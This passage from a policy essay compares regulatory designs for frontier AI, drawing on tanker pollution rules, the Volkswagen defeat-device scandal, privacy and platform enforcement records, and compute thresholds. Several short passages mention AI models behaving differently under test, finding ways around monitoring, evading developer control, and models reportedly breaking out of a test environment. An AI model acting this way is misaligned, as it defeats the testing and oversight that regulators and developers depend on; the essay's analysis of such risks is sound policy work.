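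Their advice also pairs principles with oversight, because someone has to check how companies interpret the principles if the companies' incentives differ from the public's. California adopted the principles without the oversight, since SB 53 has no routine checks on the frameworks that developers write.

Specific rules need not be in the statute. Schuett and colleagues distinguish between legislation, agency regulations and voluntary technical standards, each more detailed and usually easier to change than the one before. For example, a statute can require models to be secure while a technical standard describes the encryption. EU law gives such standards legal force through a "presumption of conformity", which means that a company following an official standard is treated as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

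Regulation can also move from rules to principles. Schuett and colleagues describe how American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Those regulators at least started with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators start with less expertise than the AI industry.

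### Making companies manage their own risk

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they affect. A technology rule tells the company what to do or install, and a performance rule tells it what result to achieve. A management rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the company to identify hazards, choose its own precautions and monitor whether they work. Safety frameworks belong to this last group. Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure as an elementary kind of management rule when it is meant to make managers pay attention to a risk, and as a goal in its own right when it is meant to inform the public.

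Their main example is food safety. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat and poultry plant to map its stages of processing, find the points where it could control contamination, set its own limit for each point, and record what it did when a reading went over the limit. Chemical plants got a similar duty in 1992, after an accident at Bhopal in India had killed more than 2,000 people.

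Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management rules work best where companies differ a lot from one another and officials find results hard to measure. Results in frontier AI are clearly hard to measure. The companies differ less, because there are only a few and they build broadly similar models, but their methods change so quickly that writing a uniform rule is difficult in much the same way.

Food inspectors may take their own samples as well as read a plant's records, and a plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules however good its plan was. Safety frameworks lack this safeguard, and a regulator can't sample for catastrophes. The closest equivalent is to buy access to a released model, like any customer, and test whether it meets the commitments in the framework.

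Coglianese and Nash (2005) found in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that this kind of duty can produce improvements, but not ones large or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. A law that relies mostly on frameworks therefore depends on a tool with a mixed record even in a field where officials could measure the pollution.

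### How outcome duties soften

A drafter who doubts that process rules work might prefer to require a result and accept no excuses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines British and European laws that do this, including EU data protection law, which makes an organisation responsible for achieving certain outcomes and for demonstrating that it has. Such duties rule out the defence that no human decided to discriminate. The Dutch tax authority made this argument after its scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected it because the authority had chosen to use the system.

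Reed and colleagues argue that these duties soften once a regulator publishes guidance. Regulators often state or imply that a company that followed the guidance will only have to fix any problem. They also expect companies to comply through internal controls, and since no controls remove all risk, a heavy penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. The duty ends up as something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

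The study, which Microsoft helped to fund, is mostly about businesses that use AI, so it applies to frontier developers only by analogy, though the analogy seems fair. If a statute says that no model may create an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, developers will ask what "unacceptable" means, the regulator will publish a document explaining it, and lawyers will treat that document as the law.

If following official guidance comes to satisfy a strict duty, the duty becomes easier to enforce, because officials can prove a departure from written guidance more easily than an unacceptable risk. But the duty will also be more moderate than the one the legislature passed, and unelected officials will have written its content. A statute can limit this effect by making compliance with guidance relevant evidence but not a complete defence.

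### Oil tankers: limits on discharge or required equipment

Oil pollution regulators tried both a strict limit and a checkable requirement on the same ships. After delivering their oil, tankers used to fill some cargo tanks with seawater for stability and wash out others. Oil left on the tank walls mixed with the water, and captains pumped the mixture into the sea. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the residue at about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker.

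MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, limits how much oil tankers may discharge at sea. Discharges near coasts must leave no visible trace. Elsewhere, a tanker may release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage. For the average tanker, the voyage limit is less than 7 tons, about one-sixtieth of what it used to discharge. Full compliance would have almost eliminated the problem.

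MARPOL also requires equipment on tankers. Segregated ballast tanks keep seawater out of the cargo tanks, and crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and newer ones needed both.

Judging by cost, the limits should have done better than the equipment requirements. Oil companies supported the limits, and most shipping states objected to the equipment. Segregated ballast added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful procedures to meet the limits could save $17,000 of oil per voyage, although on a chartered ship the savings might go to the cargo's owner.

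Tanker owners complied better with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. By 1991 about 94 percent of the large tankers built before 1980 had one system or the other, and about 98 percent of the newer ones had the equipment the treaty required for their age. Nobody measured most discharges, but oil companies' surveys in the 1970s suggested that even their own ships released roughly three times what the 1/15,000 limit would allow, and independent tankers probably released more.

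Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* attributes the difference to the design of the rules, because both applied to the same countries over the same period and both gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat. A patrol had to find a ship at sea to catch an illegal discharge, and only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute breaches of the 60-litre limit. Inspectors at ports in oil-exporting countries could spot a breach of the voyage limit, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil, but those countries had little reason to delay a customer.

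Inspectors in any port could spot missing equipment during inspections that ports already carried out, and detain the ship. Most importantly, the equipment prevented the offence. An owner who wanted to evade the rule had to do so while the ship was being built, with the shipbuilder and the certifying society watching, whereas a captain could break a discharge limit on any night at sea.

This evidence comes from one treaty and one industry. Crude-oil washing also leaves the owner with more oil to sell, which may have helped compliance. Segregated ballast is a better test because it was purely a cost to owners, and they installed it anyway.

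### Toxic air pollutants: from safe levels to available technology

A strict duty in the US Clean Air Act led to few limits on hazardous air pollutants. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list these pollutants and limit each one to a level that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". For many substances that cause cancer, scientists couldn't identify any safe level above zero, and a limit of zero could have closed whole industries. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had a deadline for setting a limit, so it avoided listing them. It set standards for only seven pollutants in twenty years.

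In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants in the statute. It required the EPA to find out what the cleanest plants in each industry were already achieving and make the rest match them, so the agency no longer had to work out what was safe before it acted. For existing plants, the standard had to be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12 percent. The EPA missed its deadlines and courts struck down several of the standards, but they eventually covered more than 170 categories of industrial source.

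This approach gave up the guarantee of safety, because a plant can match the best in its industry and still expose its neighbours to a risk that the 1970 test would have forbidden. Congress tried to recover some of that guarantee by ordering the EPA to review each standard after about eight years and tighten it if the remaining risk was too high. People living near the plants therefore got early reductions in many pollutants, but had to wait for the EPA to judge whether the reductions were enough.

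AI regulators could borrow from the Clean Air Act and require every developer to match the most careful one. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, the Act bases its standard on the average performance of the best five. At the AI frontier, the best five may be nearly every developer, so requiring their average would change little. The regulator would have to use the single best developer, which would then have a reason not to improve, since each improvement would become a duty.

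### Volkswagen and the problem of paper compliance

Both cases make checkable duties look good, but a company can respond to such duties with paper compliance, meeting the letter of a rule without producing the safety gain lawmakers wanted. Reed and colleagues see this risk in the EU AI Act. A regulator can verify that a company tested a system and completed the documents without judging the quality of either, and whether this makes anyone safer depends on how well lawmakers predicted which steps would matter. They also note that careful monitoring creates evidence against the company doing it, so a company may prefer not to know about problems with its system.

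American regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory, on a standard driving cycle, against a precise limit. Software in the cars recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by driving cars with portable measuring equipment, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

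Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of companies gaming rules. It was also a clear breach, because American law banned such "defeat devices", and it cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion. The precise rules therefore helped once someone had the evidence, but the breach went undetected for years because regulators relied on a test that the car's software could detect.

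Volkswagen's cars, like the tankers, had pollution equipment on board, so prescribing equipment would not have solved the problem. A tanker owner paid for segregated ballast mostly when buying the ship, and a captain couldn't switch the tanks off. But Volkswagen's controls increased fuel use and wear whenever they ran, and a few lines of software could turn them off without anyone seeing.

### Which AI safety practices could be prescribed now

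A practice is a good candidate for tanker-style regulation if engineers know how it prevents the harm, an inspector can see it, and the company can't easily abandon it after the inspector leaves. No AI safety practice clearly meets all three conditions.

A duty to secure model weights comes closest to being both strict and enforceable. Banks and defence contractors have used encryption, restricted access and access logs for decades, and inspectors can check for them. Staff can grant themselves exceptions later, but tamper-resistant logs would record this. These measures may not stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and they don't prevent customers from misusing the model through the company's website.

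Tests for dangerous capabilities are easy to require. Schuett and colleagues offer one possible rule, that developers must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. An official could prove that a company ran no test. But the result depends on how hard the testers try, and a company that wants a reassuring answer can try less hard. The model might also behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Reed and colleagues cite work suggesting that training may lead AI agents to find ways around monitoring, so a regulator could face this problem even with an honest company.

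Companies have a constant incentive to loosen filters that block requests for help with weapons, just as carmakers did with diesel controls, because the filters slow the service and sometimes block legitimate scientists. The remedy is to test the product that customers actually use, at times the company doesn't know about, which is how Volkswagen was caught.

Training a model not to want to cause harm is the hardest measure to prescribe. Reed and colleagues describe correcting undesired behaviour in autonomous AI as still a research topic, and a law can't require a method that researchers are still looking for. A management duty is probably the best option available here, though it has all the weaknesses that Coglianese and Nash found in such duties.

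Lawmakers could prescribe record-keeping in detail now. A duty to keep test results, access logs and release decisions for five years doesn't directly prevent harm, but it preserves the evidence needed to enforce every other duty in the table. Failing to give an official a requested record is also a breach that is easy to prove.

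## Reading the enforcement record of existing technology laws

Older laws on privacy, hiring and online platforms have the enforcement record that frontier AI law still lacks, and it shows where enforcement tends to fail. Some of the companies subject to those laws also develop AI. Google and Meta train frontier models, and X merged with the AI developer xAI in 2025, so the record includes direct evidence of how some AI developers respond to regulation.

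The size of a fine is only one of the figures that matter in an enforcement record. It also matters how many breaches the authority found, how many cases it opened, how long each case took, which sanctions survived appeal and how much money it collected. Any of these figures can mislead by itself. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, concluded 11,734 cases in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), but the regulator's running table of penalties, *Fines*, lists only four for that year.

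A low count of breaches is hard to interpret, because it can mean that companies obey the law or that nobody is checking. It helps to sort cases by the duty the company broke, since officials may take months to enforce one part of a law and years to enforce another.

### Face data in Illinois and Texas

Illinois (2008) and Texas (2009) passed similar laws on biometric identifiers, which are body measurements such as fingerprints and face geometry. Both require companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing this data. A breach is fairly easy to establish because it depends on whether the company has a record of consent.

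The laws differ mainly in their penalties and in who can sue. Illinois sets damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, and anyone whose data a company took can sue. Texas allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can seek them.

Lawsuits alleged that Facebook, now Meta, broke both laws with a feature that recognised faces in photos and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015, and the company agreed to a $650 million settlement that a judge approved in 2021, according to ABC News' *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit*. Texas sued in February 2022. Hunton's *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for Record $1.4 Billion* describes this as the first lawsuit under the 2009 law, so the larger penalty had gone unused for about 13 years. For most of that time, anyone with a Facebook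 account could see the alleged breach.

Once Texas did sue, it quickly won large settlements. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, to be paid over five years. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion, though Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025) reports that the deal also settled a suit over location tracking. A Google spokesman said the claims concerned policies the company had "long since changed".

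Meta's settlements came to roughly $50 per resident in Illinois and $45 in Texas. The maximum penalty in Texas was five to 25 times the Illinois maximum, but this made little difference to what Meta paid per person. In November 2021, after the Illinois settlement and before Texas sued, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system. The timing doesn't prove that the Illinois case was the cause, because the company may also have been worried about other regulators.

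Private lawsuits made Illinois's biometric privacy law far more likely to be enforced, and far more expensive to violate than its modest damages suggest. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Many suits were against employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the court ruled in a case against the burger chain White Castle that every scan was a separate violation. A worker who scans a finger four times a day for 250 days makes 1,000 scans a year, which comes to $1 million at $1,000 each. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

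Illinois legislators reversed that ruling in August 2024, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains. Repeated scans of the same person by the same method now count as one violation, so the worker in the example can recover $1,000. On April 1, 2026, a federal appeals court applied the new limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed. That could change companies' liability by millions or billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026).

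A drafter should therefore define what counts as one violation. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the maximum for a framework that is missing for 100 days could be $1 million or $100 million, depending on whether a court counts one violation or 100. The Illinois experience suggests that leaving this to judges can produce a penalty so large that legislators cut it.

### Cookies in France and data processing in Ireland

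Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to track the visitor for advertising. French law requires the visitor's consent first, and an inspector can test this by opening the site. In March 2020 the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, visited Google's French search page and found that the site stored advertising cookies before the visitor clicked on anything. The CNIL fined Google €100 million that December, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in January 2022.

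The CNIL fined Google another €150 million at the end of 2021 because visitors needed several clicks to refuse cookies but only one to accept them. Google added a button to reject all cookies in 2022. CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) places these cases in a programme that began with guidelines and a recommendation in 2019, so companies knew what the regulator expected before the fines started.

The fines did not end the problem. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, in both cases partly over cookies. It also gave Google six months to get valid consent when people create accounts and to stop showing advertisements among Gmail messages without consent. Privacy Laws & Business' *CNIL fines Google €325 million and Shein €150 million* reports a penalty of €100,000 a day for missing that deadline. A daily penalty is a useful addition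 to a fine because it makes continuing the breach more expensive.

France can act alone on cookies because they fall under a separate European directive. Most other privacy cases against multinational companies fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters. For many American technology companies, that country is Ireland. The Irish regulator has to consult its counterparts in other countries, and a European board settles their disagreements.

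GDPR cases are also harder to prove. For example, Meta argued that personalised advertising was part of Facebook's and Instagram's contracts with users, which would have made it lawful to process their personal data for that purpose. Irish officials could not settle this just by looking at the websites. They appear to have begun their inquiries in May 2018, judging by the inquiry numbers, and fined Meta €390 million in December 2022. The appeal was still pending in April 2026.

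By that month Ireland had imposed 35 fines worth €4.04 billion. It had collected 21 of them, but these came to only about €20 million, or half a percent of the total. Every fine above €17 million was under appeal, and Irish law makes a fine payable only after a court confirms it. Meta's largest fine was €1.2 billion. A company that can invest that amount at 4 percent earns €48 million for each year of delay, unless the law charges interest on the unpaid fine. In France, an appeal does not normally suspend a fine, so a company gains less by waiting.

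Press reports make Ireland's record of collecting fines from small offenders look worse than it is. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) reported that less than 10 percent of the €785,000 in fines from 2020 had been paid, but the regulator's table lists all six fines as collected. The two accounts are consistent if RTÉ's figures are the payments received in each calendar year, since fines from one year are often paid in the next. The error is small beside €4 billion, but it is easy to make when reading this kind of record.

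Ireland has collected only two fines from large technology companies. Twitter paid €450,000 for reporting a data breach late and documenting it badly, and Meta paid €17 million because it couldn't readily show what security measures it had in place. Both cases rested on missing or late paperwork, whereas most of the contested fines concern what companies did with personal data. But the fines that companies paid were also much smaller, and a company has less reason to spend years in court over €450,000. The record doesn't show whether the type of violation or the size of the fine explains why the companies paid.

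Comparing France with Ireland does not cleanly test cookie rules against vaguer ones, because the two countries also have different procedures. Twitter's late report of a data breach was a simple violation, yet the Irish case took nearly two years, partly because other regulators objected to the draft decision.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen job candidates or choose staff for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the software for race and sex bias each year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software. The law requires little of employers because it sets no limit on how biased the software can be, and anyone can look for the audit summary online.

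For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, so the missing audits don't show that 95 percent of employers broke it. Software counts, for instance, if an employer gives its score more weight than any other factor, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

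Lawmakers could have closed some of this gap by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to state whether the law covers it and why. A missing statement would itself be a breach. SB 53's numerical compute threshold leaves developers less room for interpretation, although outsiders still can't see how much compute they have used.

The audits that employers did post had suspiciously good results. Auditors compare the rate at which software selects each group with the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US officials who enforce discrimination law generally look more closely when a ratio is below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below that threshold. In a related study, several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

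An employer with a bad result has a good financial reason not to publish it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing the result could help rejected candidates or federal officials bring a discrimination case worth much more. Frontier developers would face the same incentive if they had to publish test results that could later be used against them in court.

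New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. City officials had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had picked these companies from researchers' lists of employers that had posted audits, so it missed any employer that had posted nothing.

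Officials relied on complaints to find other violations of Local Law 144, but few complaints reached them. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75 percent of their calls were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Job candidates who don't know that software rejected them also have no reason to complain.

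The responsible agency never had the means to do much better. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told city councillors that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint. A new commissioner has since taken over with a larger budget and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement, including on hiring tools.

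### The first fines on large platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish certain information and manage the risks they create, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission, which also enforces the AI Act's duties on frontier developers, imposed its first DSA fine in December 2025, €120 million against X.

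X broke three transparency duties. It sold blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts were genuine, kept an unreliable archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. The case, which the Commission opened in December 2023, also covered illegal content and the manipulation of information, and the Commission was still investigating those when it issued the fine. So the parts of the case that outsiders could observe finished first, although even they took two years.

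Alaphilippe (2026) notes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that X had three months to comply with the decision. X immediately called for the abolition of the EU, according to press coverage cited in SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, and the Trump administration criticised the fine. The Commission did not publish its decision. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. Keeping the reasoning secret weakens deterrence, because other platforms can't learn from the case what the Commission regards as a breach.

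The Commission's €200 million fine on the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because the DSA requires platforms to assess their own risks, much as SB 53 requires developers to write safety frameworks. Temu had written an assessment in 2024, but Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that the Commission still found a breach because the document failed to properly identify and assess the risk of illegal products on the site. Regulators can therefore punish a company for an inadequate assessment, at least when they can check it against evidence. In Temu's case, the Commission's test shoppers bought products from the site and found many that broke safety rules.

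The fine led Temu to promise a risk analysis specific to its own platform and "reliable metrics" for whether its precautions work, in a plan the Commission accepted in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* covers a second line of enforcement, over the separate duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risk. That duty is close to a duty of care.

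Risk assessments can also supply evidence in cases about whether a company has managed its risks. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. When a company keeps reporting the same risk, regulators can more easily show that its precautions are failing. This supports the argument for starting with disclosure, but the case had taken 31 months by then, and Meta can still contest the finding.

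The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the most powerful platforms treat competitors and users, comes closer to a list of bright-line rules. In April 2025 the Commission issued the first fines under it, 13 months after opening the cases. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Both companies appealed.

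Apple loosened its restrictions two months later and introduced new fees at the same time. Meta eventually agreed that, from January 2026, European users could choose to share less data for advertising. These are real changes to products, but the companies chose how to make them, and a determined company can look for a new arrangement that costs it as little as the old one.

### What made enforcement faster

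The table ranks some of these cases by speed, measured from the authority's first formal step or the filing of a lawsuit to a decision or approved settlement.

| Case | Duty | Months | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, France | Get consent before storing cookies | 9 | €100 million |
| Apple, EU (DMA) | Let developers promote outside offers | 13 | €500 million |
| Temu, EU (DSA) | Assess the risk of illegal products | 19 | €200 million |
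| Twitter, Ireland (GDPR) | Report a data breach on time and document it | 23 | €450,000 |
| X, EU (DSA) | Be transparent about accounts, advertisements and data | 24 | €120 million |
| Meta, Texas | Get consent before capturing face data | 29 | $1.4 billion |
| Meta, Ireland (GDPR) | Have a lawful reason to process personal data | 55 | €390 million |
| Facebook, Illinois | Get consent before capturing face data | 70 | $650 million |

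Clear duties did not always lead to fast enforcement. Cases under nearly the same consent rule took 29 months in Texas and 70 in Illinois, and the Commission took less time to punish Temu's poor risk assessment than X's opaque advertising archive. These are also prominent cases that ended in a payment or a fine, so they leave out cases that authorities dropped and violations they never noticed.

Whether a regulator can collect evidence without the company's help seems to matter more than whether the duty looks like a rule or a standard. The French inspector loaded a web page and the Commission's shoppers ordered goods, while the Irish regulator had to work through Meta's legal arguments. It also helps if one authority can decide alone. An easily checked duty under a slow procedure, as in Twitter's case, can take as long to enforce as a vaguer duty under a quick one.

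The months in the table leave out the time before anyone acted, which was often longer. Texas waited 13 years to use its law. New York City imposed a duty that its staff could check compliance with in an afternoon, but they mostly didn't check.

### How far this applies to frontier developers

Some of this work is easier when a law covers only a few companies. New York City would have to search thousands of employers' websites, while California has only a handful to check, so a state in California's position couldn't plausibly blame its budget for failing to look.

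The small number of frontier developers also makes the enforcement record harder to learn from. Ireland's 35 fines are enough to show that small offenders pay and large ones appeal. A frontier AI regulator might bring one case in five years, and nobody could tell from it whether the duty, the fine or the quality of the lawyers decided the result. If it brings none, the record will be as ambiguous as New York's low count, because the developers could all be complying or all be escaping notice.

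Private lawsuits are also a weaker option for frontier AI rules. In Illinois, millions of potential plaintiffs could each point to their own face or fingerprint. A developer that ignores its safety framework may not have harmed anyone yet, so few people could show a court what they had lost. California's SB 53, like the Texas law, leaves penalties to the attorney general, so enforcement depends on one office choosing to act, and in Texas that office waited a long time.

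Late enforcement does some good when a breach is continuous and each instance does little harm. When Google added a button to reject cookies in 2022, later visitors benefited. A frontier developer that skipped a test for dangerous capabilities can still run it later, but the model may already have helped someone build a weapon.

A regulator can buy access to a model, much as it would test-shop for products, to check a commitment such as refusing requests for help with weapons. This works less well for the risk that a model evades its developer's control, which might first appear inside the company, where no customer can see it. And when a regulator finds a weak filter, it has only a reason to think that a catastrophe is more likely, rather than direct evidence of harm like the illegal toys found on Temu. The company will dispute how much more likely, and similar arguments have kept the Irish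 cases in court for years.

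## Deciding which companies and models are covered

New York City's hiring law left employers to judge whether it covered them. Frontier AI law would have the same problem if it applied to "dangerous models", because a developer could claim that its model was safe. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to avoid this by basing coverage on the amount of computation used to train a model.

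### Why lawmakers count computation

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which doesn't help a company much in deciding whether its own model qualifies. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says a precise list of qualifying capabilities would be unworkable because models and their uses vary so much. It chose training compute as the criterion instead, while admitting that compute is "an imperfect proxy".

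Training compute depends on the number of parameters, or weights, in a model and the amount of data it learned from. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold.

Developers also know this number early, because they have to plan the training of a large model and set aside chips in advance. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that EU law therefore requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher EU threshold or expecting to reach it. Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities at the planning stage, because it doesn't exist yet.

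A high threshold also leaves out universities and small companies. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms make them (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made an early case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They argued that regulators should use a threshold as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which precautions a developer has to take.

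### The thresholds in force and whom they catch

| Threshold | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^23 operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU: 10^25 operations | Providers of models that the law presumes to pose "systemic risk" | The duties above, plus risk assessment, model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity |
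| California's SB 53: 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Incident reports, among others |
| SB 53: 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | The duties above, plus a safety framework, with civil penalties for breaches |

No authority publishes a list of the companies above either of the two higher thresholds. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cites a count of more than 30 models above 10^25 from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. The same site had reported 12 a month earlier, so the number is uncertain. It also doesn't show how many companies are above the threshold, because a leading company may have several such models. In August 2026 the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*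 (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. That figure doesn't show how many companies are above 10^25 either, because the Commission also supervises providers below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten firms is probably the best guide to how many companies California's threshold covers, although it includes only American firms and is more than a year old. The numbers are much larger at the EU's lowest threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be.

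The EU's 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, when far fewer models reached it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the number when it no longer reflects the state of the art, and can do so without new legislation. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

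California's threshold is harder to change. The legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so changing it would take another bill. A federal bill with the same 10^26 threshold would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

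The laws also differ on when coverage begins. The AI Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Huxiu argues that this leaves room to dispute whether the Act's safety duties apply to models like those OpenAI was still testing internally when they broke out of its test environment. SB 53 avoids this dispute by covering a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

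### Estimating a training run from outside

An official who doubts a developer's figure can estimate it from the hardware:

> Operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, and each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second.

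> 50,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

| Input | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | A rough number, from chip sales, power use or satellite images of the data centre, but not how many worked on this model |
| 2 × 10^15 operations per second | The maker's published speed, if the outsider knows the type of chip and the number format (chips run faster at lower precision) |
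| 40 percent utilisation | Very little without the company's logs |
| 90 days | Very little without the company's logs, although release dates limit the range |

An outsider can therefore roughly check half of the inputs and must guess the rest. That uncertainty doesn't change the result for this run, because the total would fall below 10^26 only if utilisation were below 13 percent or the run were shorter than 29 days. If the official thinks utilisation was 30 percent and the company says 50, their estimates are 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26, and SB 53 covers the developer either way.

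By contrast, a developer running 16,000 of the same chips at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days uses 9.95 × 10^25 operations, half a percent below California's threshold. At 41 percent, it uses 1.02 × 10^26, and the law applies. No outsider can measure utilisation to within one percentage point, and the company's own engineers might disagree about the figure.

The EU accepts some of this imprecision. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, providers may estimate compute from their hardware or from the model's design, as in the rule of thumb about parameters and tokens, if the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and they record their method. An honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 could therefore describe a model whose true total was slightly above 10^25.

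An inspector who gets access to the records can check one method against the other. If the chip logs show twice as many operations as the model's design requires, the company has to explain what the extra operations were for.

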